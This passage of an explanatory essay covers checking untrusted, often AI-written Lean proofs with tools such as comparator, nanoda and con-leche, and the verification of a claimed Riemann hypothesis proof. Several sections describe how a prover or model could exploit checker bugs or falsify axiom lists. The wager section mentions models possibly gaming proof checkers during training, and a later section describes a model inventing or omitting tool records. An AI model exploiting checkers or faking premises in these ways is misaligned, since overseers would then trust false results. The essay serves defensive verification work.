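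The same list of axioms reveals unfinished proofs, even when Lean's check marks don't. Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and fills the gap with an axiom. Suppose a model derives that Dana is not on leave from a lemma that she is a partner, and the proof of the lemma is just "sorry". The final theorem still gets its check marks because, as The Lean Language Reference explains, they don't reflect gaps in earlier results.

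The user should permit axioms only by their exact names. Recent versions of Lean create a separately named axiom for each use of compiled code, and a user could allow them all with a pattern that matches their names. Axiom Math's *verify proof*, the documentation of a proof-checking service, advises against this for untrusted code, because an adversary can give a malicious axiom a name that matches the pattern.

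Axiom lists are also unreliable if the supplier's code has already run in the same session. A Lean file can change how Lean reads the rest of the file. Max and Thomas point out that a file can redefine the syntax for theorems, so that the text no longer means what it appears to mean, and can write to disk and alter the user's copy of Lean. Such code could also falsify the list of axioms.

### Checking against a fixed statement

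In May 2025, Jason Rute set out requirements for a tool that checks untrusted proofs, in a discussion preserved in the Zulip Chat Archive. He was willing to let it wrongly reject proofs it could not handle, but it must never wrongly accept one. Comparator is an attempt to meet this kind of standard. Lean's developers built it for a series of competitions in which language models write proofs. Reservoir's *Comparator* describes how it works:

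1. The user writes the statement in a trusted challenge file. The supplier sends a solution file with the same statement and a proof.
2. Comparator builds both files in a sandbox, which restricts what their code can change, and exports the results as data.
3. It checks that the statement, and every definition it depends on, is the same in both files.
4. It checks that the proof uses only axioms on the user's list.
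5. It has Lean's kernel check the exported proof and, if the user wishes, nanoda as well.

Step 3 has to compare the definitions because a solution could otherwise keep the formula ¬L(d) but redefine L so that nobody is ever on leave.

The user must not have built the solution file before running comparator, since the solution's code could have altered the challenge file. The sandbox must also be secure, and the recommended command includes a precaution against a known vulnerability in it.

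SafeVerify, another tool listed on Reservoir, also compares a submission with a target file, replays the proofs and allows only the three standard axioms. But it reads Lean's compiled files, which Comparator's developers generally avoid loading because a carefully crafted file could be used to attack the program that reads it.

Neither kind of comparison helps if the user leaves part of the statement for the supplier to fill in. The supplier can then restate the question as the answer, as in the earlier example of x² = 4. If the challenge is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved conjecture, the supplier can answer with the hypothesis itself. According to Comparator's documentation, someone must always review such answers separately.

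Used properly, comparator stops unfinished proofs, the false Fermat proof and Hulin's bug. It does not stop the Collatz proof if it runs only Lean's kernel, because the faulty definition survives the export. A current version of nanoda would have rejected the proof.

### Why two checkers' error rates don't multiply

Suppose that each of two checkers wrongly accepts one in 1,000 of the invalid proofs that people submit by mistake. If the checkers' errors are unrelated, both accept the same invalid proof with probability

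1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

The calculation is justified for accidental errors, because people who make honest mistakes choose their proofs without regard to the bugs in either checker.

A prover that deliberately searches for an invalid proof that both checkers accept needs to find only one, which it can then resubmit and succeed every time. The one-in-a-million figure is the rate of such proofs among honest mistakes, not this prover's success rate. If the prover can run both checkers itself, and its randomly generated invalid proofs pass both at that same rate, it should find one after about a million attempts. At a millisecond per check, that takes less than 20 minutes.

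A prover can also search more efficiently than at random by studying the source code and looking for a bug in each checker separately. If it could then combine any two bugs, the effort of finding them would add up rather than multiply. Usually it can't combine them so easily, because both checkers have to accept the same text, and a proof that exploits a bug in one fails in the other.

The Collatz proof overcame this obstacle because the bug it used made Lean's kernel skip the faulty expression instead of checking it, so Kumar's proof could put anything in that place, including an expression designed to exploit nanoda's bug. According to the July 28 release notes, the Lean bug can be combined in this way with unrelated bugs in an external checker. A bug that makes a checker skip part of its input is therefore more dangerous to a system of several checkers than one that makes it accept only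 a particular wrong step.

If at least one of the two kernels is correct, no invalid proof can pass both, however cleverly the prover searches. This guarantee does not depend on probabilities. Comparator's documentation therefore assumes only that either Lean's kernel or nanoda is correct, rather than that Lean's kernel is. This assumption failed in the Collatz case because the versions of both kernels had bugs. Running an up-to-date version of each checker therefore matters, since published reports of fixed bugs save an attacker half the search against anyone who has not updated.

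### How independent Lean's checkers are

The Lean Kernel Arena tests checkers for Lean on a shared collection of proofs. A November 2026 version of its table lists 36 checkers and 97 invalid proofs. The official kernel and nanoda reject all 97. Nine of the other checkers accept at least one, with 29 wrong acceptances between them.

Six checkers accept the same invalid proof, which tests a rule for nested types. That would be extremely unlikely if those errors had fallen on the 97 proofs at random. Some of the six are probably related, since two are called metalean-slow and metalean-fast, and another two nanoclo and nanoclo-fortran. But programmers who work separately are also likely to make mistakes in the same difficult places. So even when errors are accidental, multiplying the checkers' error rates can underestimate the chance that they all accept the same invalid proof.

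According to the arena's descriptions, not all of its checkers are independent of one another. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* says that lean4lean derives directly from the official kernel and is "not really an independent implementation". In July, the Collatz bug affected lean4lean too, because its treatment of inductive types is a translation of the official code. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes sonanoda as a variant of nanoda, so sonanoda may have inherited nanoda's bugs along with its code.

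A perfect score in the arena shows only that a checker resists the tricks already included in the tests. The tests also cover only the checking of exported proofs, which Breitner calls "one puzzle piece" in the Zulip Chat Archive. They do not cover sandboxes or the programs that export proofs.

Running a second checker takes little computing time. The official kernel takes about 34 minutes to check mathlib, Lean's large mathematical library, while nanoda takes 16 minutes and the fastest checker in the table takes about one. But a user who requires several checkers to agree will reject some valid proofs. Lean4lean rejects seven of the arena's 150 valid proofs, including a large one named after the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations.

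### Checkers with a correctness proof

A checker proved correct would meet the condition that at least one kernel is right. Lean4lean's long-term aim is to be such a checker. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) reports that it can check all of mathlib, running 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel, and that Carneiro had proved parts of it correct. Because it is written in Lean, he can state and prove theorems about it in Lean.

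The work is still unfinished in the area where the Collatz bug occurred. In their post, Max and Thomas list inductive types, especially nested ones, among the last parts of lean4lean that still need formalization. They add that Lean has no complete mathematical definition of its logic apart from whatever the kernel accepts. Without one, no one can say exactly what a correct kernel should do in an unusual case.

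A correctness proof written in Lean also has to pass a Lean kernel, and a soundness bug in that kernel might let a faulty proof through. Checking the proof with an unrelated kernel reduces this risk. The proof can show that the program follows Lean's rules, but users still have to trust those rules, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem Lean cannot prove its own logic consistent if it is consistent.

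A less ambitious approach is to keep the difficult features out of the kernel, which has to be correct. Breitner has begun work on translating Lean's inductive types into simpler definitions, which a verified kernel for a simpler logic could then check. An error in the translation program might make a valid proof fail, but the kernel would still reject a proof of a false statement if the statement itself was translated correctly.

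### A wager on human review

A person may still find a proof suspicious after every program has accepted it. Max and Thomas have bet $256 on how well human review works against AI. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator and survives at least 48 hours of attention from at least two experienced Lean programmers. The flaw may be a bug in Lean or a subtle error in the statement.

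Max expects models to try to make proof checkers accept false statements, because training with a proof checker rewards any output the checker accepts. He notes that it is unclear whether OpenAI looked for the soundness bugs it reported to Lean's developers or found them because models had exploited them in training.

Thomas, who writes programs that extend Lean, also expects models to find more bugs and to cheat. He bets against Max because exploits tend to be brittle. For example, if someone writes the faulty definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary Lean code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. Investigators can run many such tests automatically on an exported proof without running the supplier's code. He worries more about a small exploit hidden in a very large proof, since a model can produce 100 million lines of code.

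Forty-eight hours is a reasonable test for a famous theorem that experts are eager to examine, but it provides little evidence about routine claims. Nobody on the Lean forum will check a certificate about whether Dana is on leave, so a user who receives hundreds of such certificates has to rely almost entirely on the programs.

### Bugs in smaller checkers

Most of the bugs found in Lean could not occur in a resolution or Fitch checker, which has no inductive types, modules or compiled proofs. The certificate is a list of formulas and citations rather than a program, so the supplier's code never runs on the user's machine. The two algorithms described earlier take the given clauses, or the premises and conclusion, from the user, not the certificate, so the supplier cannot change the statement being proved. They also check that each premise or given clause in the certificate is on the user's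 list, which serves the same purpose as listing the axioms a Lean proof uses.

Two of Lean's faults do have counterparts, one in Fitch checkers and one in the conversion to clauses. A Fitch checker that did not test whether a subproof had closed would have a bug much like Hulin's. In the conversion to clauses, names can clash. Suppose a premise is ∃x L(x), meaning that someone is on leave, and the converter names this person c although the user's formulas already use c for Rosa. The result, {L(c)}, means that Rosa is on leave, which does not follow from the premise. The check that each Skolem symbol is new prevents this error.

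The refutation checker also leaves some terms unchecked, as Lean's kernel did in the Collatz case. If a certificate substitutes a term for a variable that the clause does not contain, the checker does not inspect that term. This is harmless because the term does not appear in any later clause, whereas the expression that Lean left unchecked remained part of the accepted definition.

A simple proof checker can still have bugs. Metamath is a proof system designed to be as simple as possible, and its verifiers do little more than substitute one string of symbols for another. One person who examined them reports finding soundness bugs in a couple of the major ones, and attributes the bugs to how few people use the system or read the code. This is a single account without technical details, but it suggests that a short program can be less reliable than a longer one that more people read.

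The refutation checker given earlier shows how easily such a bug can arise. It requires line k to cite only lines i with i < k. In Python, negative positions in a list count back from the end, so −1 means the last item. A programmer who copied the test literally would allow negative numbers, so a line could cite itself. A certificate of four lines could then derive the empty clause from any set of clauses, including compatible ones. The earlier soundness proof is still correct, but it assumes that line numbers are positive, so it does not apply to this program. Testing that 1 ≤ i < k fixes the bug.

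Errors can also come from the tools used to build a checker. A bug in the gcc compiler once made the SAT solver MiniSat report that a satisfiable problem was unsatisfiable. A certificate would have exposed that error, unless the same bug also affected the checker. Compiling the checker with a second compiler, as Pollack suggests, guards against this.

Proving a checker correct is the strongest defense, and it is practical when the checker is small. Two people can first each write a refutation checker from the rules alone, without sharing code, and run both on the same invalid certificates. Someone can then prove one of the checkers correct, including its handling of line numbers, as researchers have done for LRAT checkers. One verified checker protects better than several unverified ones against a prover that searches for invalid certificates that every checker accepts, because the correctness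 proof covers all invalid certificates, not only those that someone thought to test.

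## Machine-checked proofs by language models in use

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's language model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper for referees to read. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities announced in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they had "full confidence" in the proof.

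Alpöge depends on the checkers too. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports his admission that he has not mastered large parts of the argument. According to *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, in the Hindustan Times, he also conceded in a footnote that his account of the parts Claude worked out "might make zero sense", and he said that the Lean code should settle any doubt. Anthropic had made its stock-market debut the day before, which gave skeptics a reason to distrust the company as well as the model, but with a certificate they did not have to trust either.

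### The formal statement

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any Lean proof written by AI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes them: whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the claim, whether the files build without errors, whether the theorem proved is the one announced, and whether the proof exploits a kernel bug. The Lean and Mathlib communities used these questions as their criteria.

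The formal statement comes from mathlib. In ordinary notation, where Re(s) is the real part of s, it reads:

For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ −2(n + 1) for every natural number n, and s ≠ 1, then Re(s) = 1/2.

Natural numbers start at 0 in Lean, so the second condition excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on, where mathematicians know that the zeta function is zero. The function has no value at s = 1, but Lean requires a function to have a value at every input, so mathlib assigns one and the statement excludes that point.

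This statement came from a project that *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described, and neither Alpöge nor Claude wrote it. The same project proved Dirichlet's theorem about primes in arithmetic progressions, which is some evidence that its definitions are correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities write that experts in Lean and number theory have vetted the statement, but do not name the experts. Maier adds that community members read the definitions behind the statement by hand.

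A reader who distrusts mathlib's definition of the zeta function can check Robin's inequality instead, which is known to be true if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is. Robin's inequality is the claim that, for every whole number n above 5040, the divisors of n add up to less than e^γ · n · log log n, where γ is a constant of about 0.577. Maier reports that Alpöge's proof, combined with an existing formalization, yields this inequality, and that the result passed a full run of comparator. The inequality involves only divisors, logarithms and one constant, so its formal version is easier to compare with the original.

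### Who ran which checks

Andrew Sutherland of MIT published results within hours of the announcement. The table gives the main ones from Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Build all 175,187 files | no errors |
| List the axioms behind the five main theorems | only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Compare the theorems with a separate file of statements | match |
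| Run Lean's kernel on each file | accepted |
| Run lean4lean on each file | accepted, after raising a step limit for five files |
| Run nanoda on the whole exported proof | accepted in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads |
| Run con-leche on the whole exported proof | accepted in just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |

Con-leche's acceptance is the strongest evidence in the table because con-leche has a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof. The lean4lean project was still working toward this kind of guarantee in the summer. Con-leche's creator, Joachim Breitner, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he wanted to rule out both programming errors and flaws in Lean's logic. The copy of con-leche supplied with Lean gave no verdict because it did not support one type definition in the proof, so Sutherland used a newer version. Lean4lean's acceptance adds less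 evidence because lean4lean derives from Lean's official kernel, although Maier counts it among the independently written ones.

Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic product, which would be a concern if his were the only report. Dozens of other people also built the code and obtained the same exported file. Anyone with about 100 GB of memory can download that file and run the checkers without Claude.

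The published accounts disagree on whether Lean's official kernel had checked the exported proof by November 21. The Lean and Mathlib communities list it among the programs that had. Maier writes that, as of the following morning, neither the official kernel's runs on the full export nor the kernel stages of comparator's run on the main proof had reached a verdict. The disagreement gives little reason to doubt the result, because by then the official kernel had accepted every file separately and other kernels had accepted the whole export.

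Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers have unnoticed bugs, but the formal statement could also misstate the problem. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician who was 98 or 99 percent certain of the result before the checks finished, warned that one has to make sure Lean is verifying the intended claim.

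Alpöge also claims a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, but his theorems cover only Dirichlet L-functions, a family closely related to the zeta function. Mathematicians often use the name to include broader families. In their joint statement, the communities certify only the original hypothesis.

In early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for solving the Riemann hypothesis. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era", as International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. The rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

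### OpenAI's claims

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had settled a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Clay Institute's prize problems. The problem is whether solutions of the equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time, and OpenAI's version lets a smooth outside force act on the fluid. OpenAI fully formalized its results in Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who was working on related problems with Alpöge, released three results with Lean proofs the same day and held back a fourth because its check had not finished.

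OpenAI's announcement also came with a written proof. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who conclude that the written proof and the Lean proof do not correspond. If they are right, the Lean proof can still establish the theorem, but it gives no reason to believe the written argument. A physicist who wanted to adapt a step from the written proof would have to check that step separately.

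In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts (719 by the count in Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*) from an unreleased model. Only some came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors. Even a Lean proof helps only after someone has checked it properly. According to Torres, Buzzard noted in mid-November that people had not yet run the recommended tests on many of the October results.

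A skeptic can check a manuscript that has a Lean proof by reading the formal statement and running a checker, without access to the model or trust in OpenAI's own reviewers. If there is no Lean proof, the skeptic has to trust the company or find a specialist with time to read the manuscript. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes OpenAI's proof of that hypothesis, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, as an exception among recent AI proofs because human experts had worked through it. Specialists are unlikely to do the same for hundreds of less famous results.

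Experts can also miss problems when they read a proof. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had been working on the Riemann hypothesis for almost 12 years without AI. Brian Conrad, who had been reading the draft for months, thought it was credible and had no major gaps. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems in it that they found with the help of AI models.

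### Certificates for ordinary outputs

People also want to check claims outside mathematics. Mehta mentions that researchers in France have used formal verification to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits. A language model's answers are harder to certify because they usually mix calculation with judgment. A kernel can check the calculation, but the proof has to take the judgments as premises.

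In patent analysis, for example, a product falls literally within a claim only if it has every element the claim lists. Suppose a claim lists a lid, a sensor, a battery and a wireless link, and a model reads the product's manual and scores the match for each element at 0.92, 0.85, 0.88 and 0.81. If the analyst's rule is that every score must be at least 0.8, a Lean certificate can show that the rule gives the answer "covered". It can do the same for longer calculations, such as working through forty claims that refer to one another. But the certificate does not check the scores themselves, so if the product has no battery and the battery score should have been 0.1, the answer is wrong even though the certificate is valid.

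A kernel can check a calculation that uses a model's answers without showing that the answers are correct. For example, a program might ask a model the same question 25 times and report the most common answer. If 14 of the answers are identical, the kernel can verify that 14 out of 25 is a majority, but those 14 answers may all contain the same mistake.

A system can do more when the premises are facts that a program can look up. Language models often obtain facts by calling tools, such as a database search. The system can record each call and its result where the model cannot alter them, and a small program can turn those records into premises:

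| Part of the claim about Dana | What supports it | What the user still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Dana is an auditor; Dana signed the report | an entry in the staff register and one in the signature log | the entries are true and current |
| Every auditor who signed is a partner | a comparison of both complete lists | neither list has gaps |
| No partner is on leave | a search that returned no results | the search covered the right dates and everyone's leave |
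| Dana is not on leave | a proof that the kernel checks | the kernel and the program that writes the premises are correct |

If the model invents a signature that Dana never gave, no record matches it, and the system rejects the premise before the kernel runs. No proof checker can detect this kind of faking by itself.

The model may still choose which records to use. This is harmless for the first row of the table, because adding the omitted records as premises could not make a valid deduction invalid. It is dangerous for a premise that begins with "no" or "every". If the model could delete one line from a search result before the program read it, it could make "no partner is on leave" appear true. The program therefore has to read the complete result directly from the tool.

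These examples show how such designs divide the work, but not how well a system would perform. A useful test would measure how often the premises are wrong when a system works with real documents and records, since a correct kernel already guarantees that the deduction is valid.

### Proofs that nobody can read

Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand, according to a newspaper report in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. Maynard was excited by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and he noted that no human yet fully understood it.

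The objection is that mathematicians want a proof to do more than establish that a result is true. A speaker quoted in Fortune (2026) said that to understand a result is to "make it fit in your brain" so well that you could regenerate it from the idea. A proof that people understand also gives them methods for other problems. In the discussion at Computational Complexity, one commenter pointed out that Perelman's solution to the only Clay problem solved before 2026 introduced techniques that have since had other applications. Nobody can learn techniques that way from 17 million lines of uncommented code. A written version would hardly help, since Alpöge put its length at more than 250,000 pages, although he later apologized for a joke about that figure.

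The usual reply is that assurance and understanding are separate goods, and the history of Lean has examples of each without the other. Quanta Magazine (2021) recounts that Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist, worked out a proof so complicated that he was not certain it was correct. He understood it better than anyone, but a year after writing it down he asked Buzzard whether Lean could check it. According to Lean (2026), a team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof with only minor corrections and simplified it, without fully understanding it. Their work removed Scholze's doubts, although they understood the proof less well than he did.

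Human readers cannot always be sure that a proof is correct. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* recounts that, after four years, a panel of twelve referees was "99%" sure of it. Hales then started a project to check the proof by computer, which he finished in 2014.

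A certificate can also help mathematicians understand a proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides Alpöge's proof into 14 components. For this paper, two kernels separately checked that one bound on sums over primes implies the Riemann hypothesis. That part of the argument is well understood, so mathematicians looking for the difficulty can concentrate on how the proof establishes the bound. Anyone who finds a simpler proof of the bound can run the checkers again.

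Companies can provide both a written paper and a machine-checked proof of the same result. Anthropic describes an earlier result that Claude found while attempting the Riemann hypothesis. Claude wrote it up as a paper, two of the company's mathematicians studied it, and a Lean version passed the proof-checking tool comparator.

For ordinary claims, whether the objection matters depends on what the recipient needs. A payroll office may need to know only that a benefit calculation follows the rules. A rejected applicant also needs to know which rule applied and which fact would have changed the result, so a valid 10,000-line proof is a poor answer for them.

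### What successful cases can show

A lab that attempted 1,000 open problems and proved five could publish the same five certificates as a lab that attempted only those five. Readers can therefore learn little from announced successes about how often a model succeeds or how much computing time it uses on failures.

In many fields, this kind of selection also casts doubt on the published results. If 1,000 teams test a useless drug, about 50 will get a result significant at the 5% level by chance, and a reader who sees only those 50 will be misled. Valid proofs don't have this problem, because their premises entail their conclusions however many failed attempts came first.

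Selection can still favor proofs with flaws that checkers miss. Genuine proofs of famous conjectures are so rare that a few proofs of badly written statements could outnumber them. In May 2025, *MENTA v6* (González, 2025) announced a formal proof, "verified without sorry", that a certain condition is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Five minutes later, a member of the Lean forum pointed to a comment in the code that called its zeta function a stub, meaning a placeholder. The absence of "sorry" did not show that the code used the real zeta function. Alpöge avoided the problem by using mathlib's statement.

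The certificate also doesn't show how much of the work the model did. According to Torres, *Quanta* contrasted OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt, with Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude. Steven Strogatz of Cornell compared Alpöge to a skillful jockey on a very fast horse. To judge whether Claude could have found the proof without Alpöge, a reader would need records of the work or a second attempt.

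The Riemann case does show that current checkers can handle a proof of 17 million lines, and that outsiders can check it in about a day. But those outsiders had help that most users of a language model lack, because the formal statement was already in a library that experts had examined, and the problem was famous enough for dozens of volunteers to build the code. Checking the claim about Dana would take a smaller computer, but someone would have to write its formal statement from scratch and compare it with the English.
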